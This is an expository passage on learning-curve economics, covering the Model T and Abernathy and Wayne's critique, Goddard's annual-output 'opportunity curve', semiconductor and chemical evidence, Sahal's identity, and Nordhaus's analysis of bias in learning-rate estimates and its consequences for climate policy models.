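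The $200 million is less certain than the physical facts. TIME's *Ford Loss* (1929) used the accounts Ford had to file in Massachusetts. The company's accumulated surplus had shrunk by about $72 million in 1928, after an indicated loss of some $42 million in 1927, for a two-year total of $114 million. WardsAuto repeats a reported cost of $1 million a day over a six-month changeover, or about $180 million. The estimates may differ because TIME's figure leaves out the profit Ford would have made by continuing to sell cars. An estimate that includes lost business would be higher.

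Ford could afford even $200 million. It still had a surplus of about $583 million at the end of 1928, most of it presumably earned on the Model T. By March 1929 it was outproducing Chevrolet again, by roughly 180,000 cars to 140,000, though Chevrolet retook the lead in 1931 and Ford never regained its old dominance. Abernathy and Wayne center their case on the cost of the changeover, but a full account would set that cost against the profits of the preceding nineteen years. Following the curve then looks like a good decision that Ford stuck to for too long.

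It is also unclear how much of the delay came from specialized machinery. Henry Ford had hoped to keep building the Model T while he retooled for its successor, but demand fell too quickly, and he shut down before the new car was ready. The idle months therefore include time spent finishing the design as well as replacing machines, so a company with the same factory but a finished design would have lost less.

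### Aircraft, computers and picture tubes

Abernathy and Wayne looked for the same problem in other industries. In the 1960s, Douglas Aircraft set prices and delivery dates for its jets expecting costs to fall along the usual curve. But it kept modifying the airplanes, and costs did not fall on schedule. Short of cash, the company merged with McDonnell in 1967. *Profit from the Learning Curve* had warned in 1964 that a model change can push costs back up mid-contract. Late engines and a shortage of skilled workers during the Vietnam War also hurt Douglas, so design changes were probably only part of the trouble.

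Ford failed because it had too few customers for the car, even though it had achieved the low costs it had counted on. Douglas had customers but failed because it had priced a changing airplane as if it were standardized. Both firms' forecasts ignored product change, but the two cases don't both show that cost-cutting had made a firm unable to innovate.

IBM's System/360, another of their examples, succeeded but was expensive. IBM announced it in 1964 as a single family of compatible computers that would replace several incompatible lines. The company had to start manufacturing its own circuit modules, build new plants and write a lot of software. The effort cost about $5 billion, more than IBM's annual revenue at the time. Unlike Ford, IBM began while its existing machines were still selling, so it could pay for the change out of current business.

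In their case of television tubes, as with the television parts that Henderson described, the predicted cost depends on which products are counted together. Suppose a manufacturer has made a million monochrome tubes and then makes its first 10,000 color tubes. Its total output of tubes has grown by 1%, so a curve for all tubes would predict almost no change in cost. If color tubes have their own count, the manufacturer will reach several doublings within the first year or so and can expect cost to fall quickly from a high starting point. With separate counts, a product change moves the firm back to the steep part of a new curve more than it ends learning.

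### Two remedies

Abernathy and Wayne suggested two ways to manage the conflict. A firm can redesign its product at regular intervals, accepting a rise in costs each time, or it can give new products to a separate organization and leave the existing one to cut costs.

At high volume, regular redesign loses less learning than one might expect. Suppose a redesign replaces parts that make up a fifth of a car's cost, and each new part still costs twice as much as the old one after the first 10,000 cars. The car then costs 20% more. If the new parts follow an 85% curve, they reach the old cost after a little over four doublings, or about 193,000 cars. At Ford's peak rate of two million cars a year, that takes another five weeks. The machines are likely to be the larger expense, so a firm that plans to redesign regularly has reason to buy more adaptable ones, even though they cost more to run.

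Setting up a separate organization for a new product deals with people and routines rather than machines. Utterback argues that the division that knows the new product's customers is often the one whose rules and rewards suit the old product. Its managers look good when output is steady and predictable. Moving the new product elsewhere protects it for a while, but the firm eventually has to produce it in volume, probably in the plant that the firm kept apart. AcaWiki's summary of the article, *Limits of the learning curve*, gives this difficulty of switching between the two sets of conditions as the general lesson. Abernathy developed it into a 1978 book, which Brunner, Staats and Tushman cite for the view that gains in efficiency can have serious drawbacks.

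### What exactly is limited

Abernathy and Wayne said that Ford's experience does not refute the learning curve for a standardized product. They did not claim that the Model T stopped getting cheaper to make, though "product change ends the curve" can suggest this. Ford ran out of people who wanted to buy another Model T at a price it could afford to charge.

Their contrast between exhausted savings and changing demand is a little too sharp. At two million cars a year, Ford would have needed seven and a half years to double its total of 15 million. On an 85% curve, that doubling would have cut cost by 15%, or about 2% a year, which is roughly $6 on a $300 car. Eli and colleagues allow $85 for the electric starter and demountable wheels that became standard on the Model T in 1926, which is more than a buyer would have saved from over a decade of further learning. Each doubling may still have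 cut cost by the same percentage, but the saving per year had become trivial compared with what customers would pay for a better car. This is partly why product change mattered so much in 1927.

Whether a product change interrupts the curve also depends on whether the curve tracks a model, a firm or an industry. The Model T's cumulative output stopped growing in 1927. The Model A raised Ford's costs for a time, so a cost curve for all Ford cars would show a bump. The industry's curve may not have been interrupted. Eli and colleagues cite work by Raff and Trajtenberg, who found a large decline in the quality-adjusted price of American cars before the Second World War. Buyers were getting more car for their money even as the Model T went out of production. The end of the Model T was a crisis for Ford's managers, but a forecaster of industry costs could treat it as a detail.

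Some products also last far longer than the Model T. Utterback follows the electric light bulb from 1909, when its basic design was in place, to 1955. The price of a 60-watt bulb fell from $1.60 to 20 cents, unadjusted for inflation, and direct labor fell from 3 minutes per bulb to 0.18. A single machine with a few attendants replaced more than 11 separate operations. The process had become about as specialized as possible, yet no crisis came in those 46 years because the improvements, including a 175% increase in light output, fit the same basic design. We therefore can't predict the limit from specialization alone. It depends on whether the existing design can meet customers' next demand, which the learning curve doesn't show.

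### How much the Ford case can support

The 85% curve tracks prices rather than costs. Henry Ford wrote in 1922 that he cut the price first and used the lower price to force costs down. If he also accepted a thinner margin, price fell faster than cost. Suppose manufacturing cost was 70% of a $3,000 price at the start and 93% of a $900 price at the end. Cost would have fallen from $2,100 to $837, giving a cost curve of about 88% instead of 85%. The 70% is an assumption, and the 93% applied to some models. Cost still falls steeply after this adjustment, so using prices distorts the measured slope more than it weakens the argument.

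The single slope also hides an uneven history. In Eli and colleagues' data, the real price of the Model T roughly halved between 1909 and 1915 and halved again by 1921. Ford had built about 800,000 of the cars by 1915 and about five million by 1921. Counting from the end of the first model year, cumulative output doubled a little over six times during the first halving and fewer than three times during the second, so the price followed something like a 90% curve and then a 77% one. During the second period, consumer prices rose by about three-quarters while the Model T's list price fell only moderately. Cutting the list price during such inflation was a real achievement, but it may owe as much to a squeezed margin and a determined owner as to the number of cars already built.

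Henry Ford's stubbornness also complicates the wider argument. He bought out the other shareholders in 1919 and could then do what he liked. He distrusted office staff, disliked frequent model changes, and kept the Model T despite his own staff's pleas. A board of directors might have replaced the car, or him, several years earlier. Abernathy and Wayne could reply that falling costs and rising sales make an owner's stubbornness look wise, as they did for most of the Model T's life. But we can't separate the effects of the strategy from those of Ford's temperament by studying one company under one unusual man. Abernathy and Wayne also picked the most standardized car of its day, with a famously bad ending, which makes it a vivid illustration but a poor basis for estimating how often such strategies fail.

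Semiconductors offer some support for Abernathy and Wayne's argument from outside the car industry. Utterback draws on John Tilton's history of the years 1950 to 1968. Three established makers of vacuum tubes, General Electric, Philco and RCA, responded to new competitors by concentrating on process innovation. By 1966 they had 18% of the market, while three newcomers that had concentrated on new products had 42%. However, the tube makers' skill in an older technology may have held them back more than any attempt to follow a cost curve.

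General Motors is the hardest case for Abernathy and Wayne to explain. It caused much of the change in demand that ended the Model T, which fits their argument. But it also made cars in very large numbers while changing them often, which suggests that the conflict between low cost and product change depends on how a firm builds its factories. Hounshell's manufacturing history follows its chapter on Ford's rise with one on the limits of Fordism and the coming of "flexible mass production". William Knudsen, a former Ford production manager, ran Chevrolet from 1924 and equipped its plants with more adaptable machines. When Chevrolet replaced its four-cylinder engine with a six for the 1929 model year, the changeover took about three weeks.

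Abernathy and Wayne can fairly answer that flexibility raised Chevrolet's costs. Eli and colleagues report economic historian Daniel Raff's estimate that Chevrolet roughly matched Ford's unit costs only in 1926 or 1927, so for years it survived by offering a car people would pay extra for. Yet by the time it caught up, Chevrolet had built only about a fifth as many cars as Ford. If each firm had followed its own 85% curve from the same starting cost, Chevrolet's cars should still have cost over 40% more to make. But Knudsen had taken some of Ford's experience with him, and machine makers sold to everyone. After building 15 million cars, Ford had very little cost advantage over a competitor that could also change its product.

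## Goddard: annual output explains what cumulative output hides

Chevrolet's success in matching Ford's unit costs is easier to explain if cost depends on annual output. By then the two firms were much closer in annual output than in cumulative output, and the millions of cars Ford had built in earlier years would no longer have lowered its costs.

Charles Goddard, who worked at Bell Laboratories in Pennsylvania, made the general case for annual output in *Debunking the Learning Curve* (1982), an article in an engineering journal. Despite the title, he wrote that "there is nothing wrong with the learning curve". He objected to its horizontal axis, cumulative output, which combines annual output and time in a single number and so "hides more than it reveals". One plant may have made 1,000 units at 100 a year for ten years, and another may have made 1,000 at 500 a year for two. The learning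 curve assigns both the same cost, although the faster plant would have had good reason to buy different machines.

### The same curve on a different axis

Goddard showed that every well-behaved learning curve has a matching relation between unit cost and annual output, which he named the opportunity curve. The match is easiest to see under steady growth, which keeps cumulative output at a fixed multiple of annual output. If a factory makes 100 units this year and has always grown by 25% a year, it made 80 last year, 64 the year before and so on, and the whole series adds up to 500. In general,

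cumulative output = annual output × (1 + g) / g

where g is the growth rate. The multiple is 5 at 25% growth, 11 at 10% and 3 at 50%. Putting five times annual output into Wright's law gives

unit cost = a × (5 × annual output)^(−b) = (a × 5^(−b)) × (annual output)^(−b)

The exponent is the same, and only the constant in front changes, to about 0.6 times a on an 80% curve. On logarithmic axes, the opportunity curve is a straight line parallel to the learning curve and to its left.

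The ratio of cumulative to annual output is not constant when production has just begun. If output grows by 25% a year from a product's first year, cumulative output equals annual output in year 1 and is about 4.5 times as large in year 10. Over that period annual output grows 7.5-fold and cumulative output 33-fold, so a cost that falls 20% per doubling of cumulative output falls by an average of about 32% per doubling of annual output. The two curves can't both be straight on log-log axes, so in principle an analyst could choose between them, but in practice design changes and erratic prices in the first few years make this difficult.

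For established products, cumulative output is often close to a constant multiple of annual output. In the data behind *How well do experience curves predict technological progress*, annual output of solar modules grew by about 37% a year on average, and so did cumulative output. For DRAMs, the chips that serve as a computer's working memory, the figures are 87% and 89%. Black-and-white televisions fit less well, at 10% and 14%. Part of the agreement, however, comes from how cumulative output was estimated. Records seldom go back to the first unit, so the researchers estimated the missing production by assuming that output had already been growing at its later average rate.

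### Growth, machines and larger batches

When output grows steadily, the two curves are equivalent, so choosing between them requires an argument about causes. Goddard argued that growth in annual demand gives a manufacturer both the opportunity and the money to mechanize and to install facilities for larger batches. Without growth, firms do much less of either. He was writing about "process dominated manufacture" and developed the idea from data on the US integrated-circuit industry.

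Integrated circuits illustrate the argument well. Pozdena, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, wrote that silicon wafers in the 1980s went through 50 to 100 processing steps, including chemical and heat treatment, and that a single wafer could yield a hundred or more chips. Suppose one run of a furnace costs $1,000 whether the furnace holds 50 wafers or 200. Heating then costs $20 a wafer in the small furnace and $5 in the large one, but only a plant with enough orders can fill the large one. The saving depends on how many wafers the plant processes in a week, not on how many it processed in earlier years.

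Chips also fit poorly with Hirschmann's view that machine-heavy work follows a shallow curve of about 90%. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that the standard estimate for integrated circuits was a 28% fall in cost per doubling of cumulative output, which is a 72% curve. Better machines and larger batches would explain such a steep decline more easily than practice would.

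Growth may also matter because it keeps a factory's equipment new, which fits Goddard's account. A plant whose output grows by 25% a year triples its capacity in five years, so at least two-thirds of its machines are less than five years old. If output is flat and machines last ten years, only half are that new. Newer machines incorporate what their makers have learned since building the older ones. A growing firm can therefore gain on a stagnant one of the same size, even if neither learns anything from its own production.

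### When growth slows or stops

The two explanations give different forecasts as soon as the growth rate changes. In the table, a product has a unit cost of $100, annual output of 100 units and cumulative output of 500 units, after a long period of 25% annual growth. Cost falls by 20% with each doubling of whichever kind of output determines it.

| What happens next | Annual output at the end | Cumulative output at the end | Unit cost if it follows cumulative output | Unit cost if it follows annual output |
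|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% growth for 5 more years | 305 | 1,526 | $70 | $70 |
| 5% growth for 10 years | 163 | 1,821 | $66 | $85 |
| No growth for 5 years | 100 | 1,000 | $80 | $100 |
| Output halves and stays there for 10 years | 50 | 1,000 | $80 | $125 |

If output keeps growing at its earlier rate, both Wright's law and the opportunity curve predict that unit cost will fall by about 30%. If output stays flat for five years, cumulative output still doubles, so Wright's law predicts a 20% fall while the opportunity curve predicts none. If output halves, Wright's law still predicts a fall, but the opportunity curve predicts a rise.

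Slower growth is probably the most common case. If the opportunity curve is correct, an analyst who plots this product's cost against cumulative output will see an 80% curve flatten to about 92% over the ten years. Goddard's account could explain why productivity levelled off in many of the machine-intensive plants that Baloff studied. But a flatter curve doesn't prove his account, because Asher had shown that a total cost curve also flattens when its component costs fall at different rates.

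The $125 in the last row follows from the formula more than from Goddard's explanation. If growth pays for mechanization, an end to growth should stop unit cost from falling further but not raise it, because the firm keeps the machines it has already bought. Unit cost may still rise when orders fall, because the firm has to spread the same rent and equipment costs over fewer units. If these fixed costs make up a quarter of unit cost, halving output raises unit cost by 25%. But that increase comes from idle capacity, and the firm can reverse much of it by closing part of the plant.

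The forecast of no change under flat output goes slightly further than Goddard did. He held that a lack of growth "seriously" curtails mechanization and larger batches, which still allows some improvement, such as when a firm with flat sales replaces an old machine with a better one.

Later writers have mostly kept the formula and dropped the explanation. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, describe Goddard's hypothesis as progress driven "purely by economies of scale" and write it as

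unit cost = a × (annual output)^(−b)

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) also summarizes Goddard's proposal as a power law in the rate of production. This simplification makes the idea easy to test, since it requires only a series of costs and a series of annual outputs. But it gives a growing firm and a stagnant firm the same cost whenever their annual output is the same, and it leaves out the money that growth provides. A bad forecast from this formula is therefore stronger evidence against pure economies of scale than against Goddard's full proposal. Nagy and colleagues' forecasting test was also limited because annual output rarely fell much in their data.

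### A different reason to want market share

Goddard agreed with the Boston Consulting Group that a large market share lowers a firm's costs. He concluded that a firm with a very significant share will have a cost advantage, either across the whole market or in a separate sector of the technology. He combined the opportunity curve with what he called the "warranted growth curve" to analyze corporate strategy. Such analysis requires a second relation because the opportunity curve gives the cost at each level of annual output but not how fast output will grow.

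In practice, Goddard's view differs from Henderson's advice on how long the leader's cost advantage lasts. Suppose a leader sells 400 units a year and its rival 200, after both have grown by 25% a year for a long time. Their cumulative outputs are 2,000 and 1,000 units. With a 20% learning rate, the leader's cost is 20% lower whether cost depends on annual or cumulative output. The market then stops growing, and the rival wins enough customers that each firm sells 300 units a year.

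If cumulative output determines cost, the leader keeps an advantage for years. After five years, the leader has made 3,500 units and its rival 2,500, and the leader's cost is still 10% lower. If annual output determines cost, the advantage disappears as soon as the rival has installed equipment for the larger volume. Selling below cost early to gain share is then much riskier, because the firm has to defend its volume every year to keep its cost advantage. A newcomer with enough capital and customers could also match the leader's cost without first producing as many units.

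Goddard's mention of separate sectors could matter to smaller firms, because a company with 5% of the whole chip market might make most of the chips of one specialized kind. If those chips need their own process, the company could have the largest batches and the lowest cost in that sector. A count of all the chips each firm has ever made would not show this advantage.

### How far chip prices can settle the matter

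The famous 28% estimate can't show whether annual or cumulative output was responsible. Irwin and Klenow traced it to a 1979 US Department of Commerce report that compared industry output with average prices in constant dollars from 1964 to 1975. The comparison had at most a dozen annual observations from a young industry, used prices instead of costs, and controlled for no other factors.

Reverse causality is also a more serious problem for annual output than for cumulative output. If a price cut raises this year's sales by 20%, annual output rises by 20% too, but in an industry that has been growing by 25% a year, cumulative output ends the year only 4% higher than it would have been without the cut. A chart of price against annual output may therefore show mainly how buyers respond to price.

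Buyers' response to lower prices could be large enough to produce the whole curve. Irwin and Klenow cite estimates that a 1% fall in the price of chips raises sales by roughly 1.5 to 2.3%. If the figure is 2.1%, and chips become cheaper only because of discoveries made outside the industry, each doubling of annual output will accompany a 28% fall in price, even though output has no effect on cost. Actual demand also grew because people found new uses for chips, so the historical curve doesn't reflect only buyers' response to price. Still, we can infer very little about what happens inside a factory from the curve's steepness alone.

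DRAMs allow a better comparison because each generation has a short life. Sales of the 4K chip, which stored about 4,000 bits, peaked and then fell sharply once the 16K chip offered cheaper storage per bit. Annual output fell while cumulative output kept rising. Pozdena used quarterly data from 1976 to 1985 on four generations and related the price per bit to current output, cumulative output, time and several other variables.

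Higher current output per firm, higher cumulative output and the passage of time each separately lowered price. The effect of current output continued until the average firm made about 5.4 million 64K chips a quarter, more than four times the average output. If these results are right, Goddard was correct that annual output matters but wrong to make it the whole explanation. The evidence is still indirect, because the price of an old chip has to fall when a better one arrives, whatever the old one costs to make. That fall can easily appear in a regression as an effect of cumulative output, which is high by then.

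Other studies of the same product don't agree. Irwin and Klenow report that Gruber, in 1992, found no significant learning in DRAMs after including current output and time. That result is consistent with Goddard, though the variables may have moved too closely together for Gruber's regression to detect real learning. Using firm-level data from 1974 to 1992, Irwin and Klenow found an average learning rate of 20%, but their cost equation has no separate term for a firm's current scale, so it can't show how much of the 20% came from scale.

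Evidence from inside the plants is less favorable to larger batches. Pozdena studied 386 fabrication lines in the United States and Japan as of June 1986. For the American lines, Pozdena estimated that doubling both workers and equipment multiplied output by about 1.85, which was statistically indistinguishable from doubling it. Larger lines had no clear advantage, and the industry had usually expanded by adding lines instead of enlarging them. Pozdena measured output by the area of silicon processed, so the estimate would not reflect any advantage larger lines had in producing working chips.

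Pozdena thought the important economies of scale probably came from the firm as a whole, which had to pay for designing and testing a chip before selling any. For a new microprocessor, that could cost as much as $100 million. At that cost, a firm that sells a million chips has to recover $100 from each, while one that sells ten million has to recover only $10. This saving depends on total sales over the life of the design, not on annual output alone. A firm that sells a million chips a year for ten years has to recover $10 from each, and so does one that sells five million a year for two years.

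Chip makers could also save money without increasing batch size. Early in a chip's life, as many as 90% of the chips on a wafer might be defective, and experience could eventually reduce that to under 10%. The same wafer then yields nine times as many usable chips, so if it costs the same to process, the cost per usable chip falls by almost 90%. Irwin and Klenow caution that this improvement may require monitoring by managers as well as production experience. Better equipment may also have contributed, in which case Goddard's explanation would account for part of the savings.

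Chemicals should be a favorable case for Goddard, because making them depends mostly on process equipment. But Lieberman (1984), in *The Learning Curve and Pricing in the Chemical Processing Industries*, studied 37 chemical products and found that economies of scale were small compared with learning. Learning followed the industry's cumulative output and cumulative investment, and its rate varied with research spending and capital intensity.

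These results count against annual output as the main cause, but the role of investment partly supports Goddard's explanation. In his account, growth lowers cost by leading firms to buy machines. Cumulative investment may measure that process better than annual output does, since a machine bought during a year of growth can keep saving money after growth stops.

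## The view that costs fall with time, whatever is produced

Wright's law and Goddard's opportunity curve both tie a product's cost to how much of it people make. But the cost of building a radio can fall even at a factory that builds the same few thousand every year, because suppliers sell it better transistors and toolmakers sell it better machines. Economists call this exogenous progress, meaning that the cost would have fallen over time however much of the product was made. If exogenous progress accounts for most of the decline, a learning curve mainly shows that output rose in the same years that cost fell.

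Forecasters use a pure version of this view, called Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage a year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* cites Funk and Magee, who noted in 2015 that some technologies improved significantly with almost no production experience. Learning on the factory floor can't explain those gains. Laboratory research can, but it takes money and effort, so it isn't quite the same as the passage of time.

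### Sahal's identity

Sahal's point that Wright's law can hold without any learning takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose cost falls at a rate m a year and cumulative output grows at a rate g a year, both continuously compounded. With natural logarithms, and t for the number of years,

log(cost) = A − m × t

log(cumulative output) = B + g × t

where A and B are the starting values. Solving the output equation for t and putting the result into the cost equation gives

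log(cost) = (A + B × m/g) − (m/g) × log(cumulative output)

If cost falls exponentially at rate m while cumulative output grows exponentially at rate g, cost follows Wright's law with an exponent of m/g, even though the derivation doesn't assume that cost depends on output. For example, if output grows 25% a year and cost falls about 7% a year, g is 0.223 and m is 0.072, so m/g is 0.32, the exponent of an 80% curve.

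A measured learning rate depends as much on how fast output grew as on how fast cost fell. The costs of titanium dioxide (a white pigment), beer and wind turbines fell at almost the same yearly rate in the data behind *How well do experience curves predict technological progress*, but their learning rates differ widely.

| Product | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly growth in cumulative output | m/g | Fitted exponent | Learning rate |
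|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide | 3.7% | 3.1% | 1.19 | 1.19 | 56% |
| Beer | 3.6% | 14.6% | 0.25 | 0.24 | 15% |
| Wind turbines | 3.8% | 35.7% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 5% |
| Solar modules | 12.1% | 31.8% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 23% |

Pigment makers are unlikely to learn eleven times as well as makers of wind turbines. Cumulative pigment output grows 3.1% a year, so it takes 22 years to double, and many other kinds of progress can happen in that time. In the extreme case of milk, an exponent of about 2.6 implies an 83% improvement per doubling, but a doubling takes roughly a century at milk's growth rate.

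Nagy and colleagues compared the fitted exponent with m/g, the rate of cost decline divided by the rate of output growth, for 62 technologies and found close agreement. This confirms that cost and output both changed fairly steadily, but a true learning curve would produce the same agreement. If cost follows Wright's law with exponent b while output grows at a steady rate g, cost falls at a steady rate of b × g a year and appears to depend only on the date.

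Adding up output over time smooths out swings in its growth. For primary aluminum, the standard deviation of yearly growth was about 26 percentage points for annual output but only 4 for cumulative output.

### When falling prices raise output

Steady growth in output may result from falling cost. In the solar example from Clancy's *How useful are learning curves, really?*, the price falls 20% every two years, and each cut doubles sales. By 1976 the industry has sold 0.4 megawatts in total, half of that in the latest two years. It sells 0.4 megawatts in the next two years and 0.8 in the two years after that, bringing the total to 0.8 and then 1.6. Prices and cumulative sales fit an 80% learning curve only because buyers respond to price.

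Clancy's buyers respond very strongly to price. For sales to double when the price falls by 20%, the elasticity of demand has to be about 3.1, so a 1% price cut raises sales by about 3.1%. If only price affects demand, the false curve's exponent is 1 divided by the elasticity. With an elasticity of 1, cost would appear to halve at every doubling, which is much steeper than most published curves. Reverse causality alone therefore doesn't easily produce a believable 80% curve. The explanation is more plausible when demand also grows for other reasons, such as rising population and income.

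### Nordhaus's model

Nordhaus (2009), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, combined learning, exogenous progress and growing demand in one model. Cost falls because firms learn, with a true exponent b, and because of exogenous progress at a rate h a year. Price moves in proportion to cost. Demand grows because the price falls, with elasticity e, and because population and income rise, which adds z a year. If output grows at a steady rate g, then

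yearly fall in cost = h + b × g

g = e × (yearly fall in cost) + z

An analyst who plots cost against cumulative output measures the yearly fall in cost divided by g. Solving the equations gives

measured exponent = (h + b × z) / (e × h + z)

To recover the true b, the analyst would need reliable estimates of h, e and z, which the plot does not provide.

Nordhaus's typical industry has a price elasticity of demand of 1, independent demand growth of 4% a year and exogenous progress of 1% a year. If its firms learn nothing, cost still falls by 1% a year. This adds 1% a year to sales, on top of the 4% from population and income, so output grows by 5% a year. The measured exponent is the rate of cost decline divided by the rate of output growth, or 0.2, which implies a learning rate of 13%. If the true exponent is 0.25, output grows by 6.7% a year, cost falls by 2.7%, and the measured exponent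 is 0.4. An analyst would report that cost falls by 24% per doubling of output, when learning accounts for only 16%.

The result is easier to interpret after dividing the cost equation by g:

measured exponent = b + h/g

The error in the measured exponent is the rate of exogenous progress divided by the growth rate of output. If exogenous progress is 1% a year, the error is 0.33 in an industry that grows by 3% a year and 0.03 in one that grows by 30%. Without exogenous progress, the measured exponent is correct however strongly buyers respond to price, but only because growth in the model is perfectly steady. When costs fluctuate from year to year, buyers' responses can still distort the estimate.

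In terms of the original quantities, the bias is upward when e × b is below 1. With an exponent of 0.25, the bias is upward for any elasticity below 4. The 2009 paper and Nordhaus (2011), a workshop summary with the same title, both reverse this inequality, but the formula and the worked examples are right. When e × b is above 1, the model has no steady growth, because each price cut raises output enough to cause an even larger price cut.

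The bias can also be downward if outside forces raise costs. Nagy and colleagues mention that more expensive materials pushed up the cost of solar power toward the end of their 1977–2009 data. A regression covering only such years would understate any learning.

Nordhaus counts every source of cost reduction other than the learning curve as exogenous, including research and economies of scale. This broad definition suits a warning about regressions, but it weakens the model as support for the view that costs fall with time whatever is produced. Economies of scale depend on output, as Goddard insisted, and firms often pay for research out of their sales. An industry with a high rate of exogenous progress, h, might therefore stop progressing if people stopped buying its product.

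If learning explains the whole 12.1% yearly fall in solar costs, the learning rate is 23%. If 4 percentage points of the fall had other causes, the rate is 16%; if 8 points did, it is 9%; and if the whole fall did, it is zero. All four rates fit the long-run trend equally well, but a government that paid for one extra doubling of output would get a 23% cost reduction in the first case and none in the last.

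### The test on American industries

Nordhaus first tried the regression on the US business sector outside farming, where productivity grew by about 1.05% a year from 1948 to 2007. He estimated the sector's cumulative output back to 1800. With cumulative output as the only explanatory variable, the learning exponent was 0.278, or a believable learning rate of about 18%. When he added a time trend, the exponent rose to 2.15.

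Cumulative output grew by roughly 3.8% a year, so learning with an exponent of 2.15 would by itself have raised productivity by about 8% a year. To match actual productivity growth, the time trend has to subtract about 7 percentage points a year. Nobody thinks that American technology apart from learning got 7% worse every year. The regression could not separate the effects of cumulative output and time, so its estimates of both are huge and nearly cancel.

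He then estimated learning exponents for 34 industries, including farms, motor vehicles, air transportation and publishing, with data from 1947 or 1959 to 2007. He measured the fall in cost by comparing each industry's prices with average hourly earnings, so a product whose price rose more slowly than wages counted as getting cheaper.

Only 4 of the 34 exponents lay between 0 and 0.5, the range that Nordhaus considered plausible. The median was 1.16, which implies that cost falls by 55% at every doubling, and the largest was 10.1. When he allowed for a time trend, the new estimates had almost no correlation (0.009) with the originals.

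An exponent above 1 can arise when a product's cost falls at a faster rate than its output grows. If a product gets 3% cheaper relative to wages each year and its output grows by 2.5% a year, its exponent will be 1.2, whatever made it cheaper. Large, mature industries often grow at about that rate, and the error h/g is greatest when growth is slow.

Nordhaus defended using such broad industries by arguing that government statisticians prepare their price and output figures with unusual care. His appendix also shows that an industry's curve can be a fair average of the curves for its separate processes. One condition is that processes with faster learning do not also grow faster. But his model implies that these processes do grow faster, other things equal, because faster learning lowers the price, which raises sales.

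The industries are also much broader than the single airplane model that Wright studied. "Computer and electronic products" covers thousands of goods that manufacturers introduced at different times. As with the first color television tubes, any learning on a new product would be almost impossible to see in a count of the whole industry's output.

### Finding learning in data that contain none

Collinearity makes estimates imprecise, but a regression can also give a precise estimate of an effect that doesn't exist. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, examined research on whether organizations learn from their mistakes. Such research commonly relates the chance of success to running totals of past successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder created placebo data sets with no learning in them and got strongly significant evidence of learning from failure every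 time they ran the standard regressions.

They traced the false results to two problems. The first is a mechanical relationship that pushes the estimate away from zero even in random data, presumably because the running totals consist of the same successes and failures that the regression is meant to explain. The second is a unit root, which means that each random shock stays in the total permanently. Standard tests then give significant results far too often.

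Cumulative output isn't calculated from unit cost, so the mechanical problem doesn't carry over directly to Wright's law, but the unit-root problem may. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* reports a warning sign of spurious regression in about half of the products studied. The researchers therefore related yearly changes in cost to yearly changes in cumulative output, instead of comparing their levels. They conceded that this doesn't solve the problem well, because cumulative output grows so smoothly.

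Regressions on time can also find trends that don't exist. In *Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, Nelson and Kang (1984) regressed random walks on time. A random walk is a series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step, and theirs had no underlying trend. Yet time appeared to explain about 44% of the variation, however long the series was. Two unrelated random walks can also appear related after an analyst removes a time trend from each. A regression that includes both the year and cumulative output is therefore not a fair comparison of the two, and a significant time trend is weak evidence for exogenous progress.

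Hall and Howell (1985), in *The experience curve from the economist's perspective*, had already concluded that experience curves were partly spurious. They accepted some learning by doing, but thought that a plant exhausts its benefits relatively early. If so, something else must explain the later part of a curve that continues for decades.

### What the error does to a policy model

Energy and climate models often select technologies by comparing their costs over many decades. If a technology has a learning curve, making one more unit today lowers the cost of every later unit, so the full marginal cost of today's unit is its current cost minus the present value of those savings. If the learning exponent is too high, the model overstates the savings and favors technologies whose costs seem to fall quickly as production grows, even if those costs fell for other reasons.

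In 2009 Nordhaus calculated how far a model would understate full marginal cost if it assumed a learning exponent of 0.2 for a technology whose progress is really exogenous. With a discount rate of 5%, the model would understate the cost by 51% if output grows by 3% a year and by 39% if it grows by 10%. A unit that costs $100 would then appear to cost $49 or $61, less than an alternative that costs $70.

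These figures are probably too high. In 2011 Nordhaus replaced the numerical calculation with a formula that is simple enough to check by hand. One extra unit adds 1 to cumulative output for good, which lowers the cost of each later unit by a fraction b/(cumulative output). Under steady growth, a year's output is g times cumulative output, so the yearly saving is b × g times the cost of a unit. That saving shrinks as the cost itself falls, and it is worth less the further off it lies. With a discount rate r and no exogenous progress, the savings add up to this share of the current unit cost:

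b × g / (r + b × g)

The formula gives 11% instead of 51% for the slower-growing technology, and 29% instead of 39% for the faster-growing one. With the formula, the savings increase when output grows faster, as Nordhaus wrote in 2009 that they should, whereas the 2009 figures for this case decrease. The error can still be serious. With an exponent of 0.2 and a 5% discount rate, the model would understate cost by half if output grew by 25% a year, although no technology can grow that fast for as long as the formula assumes.

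The same calculation can justify a subsidy. Nordhaus gets a saving of about 37% of current cost, assuming an exponent of 0.3, output growth of 10% a year and a 5% discount rate. If the learning is real and producers ignore the future savings, a subsidy of that size would be efficient in his idealized competitive market. If the exponent came from exogenous progress, the government would pay for savings that would have happened anyway.

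Nordhaus also saw a risk in leaving learning out of models. He noted in 2011 that most climate models treat technological change as exogenous, and he suspected that this makes cutting emissions look more expensive than it is. His wording about models that include learning also became milder. The 2009 abstract called the learning model "a dangerous modeling strategy", while the abstract of Nordhaus (2014), the version in the *Energy Journal*, refers to "major potential problems".

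### Why learning may still be real

Nordhaus showed that the usual regression cannot identify learning, but this does not mean that learning is absent, and he saw "little doubt that productivity benefits from experience". Clancy draws the same distinction and concludes that the case for learning needs other kinds of evidence. The case for exogenous progress also needs other evidence, because learning would produce the same steady yearly fall in cost in a steadily growing industry.

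The effect of cumulative output on costs is especially hard to detect in broad industries, because at 3% growth a sixty-year record contains fewer than three doublings. A new aircraft plant, by contrast, might go from its 10th airplane to its 1,000th in two years. Its cumulative output would then grow at a continuously compounded rate of 230% a year, and even exogenous progress of 5% a year would add only about 0.02 to the measured exponent. Nordhaus's objection is therefore much weaker for the wartime factories that made the learning curve famous than for the solar and wind curves in climate models.

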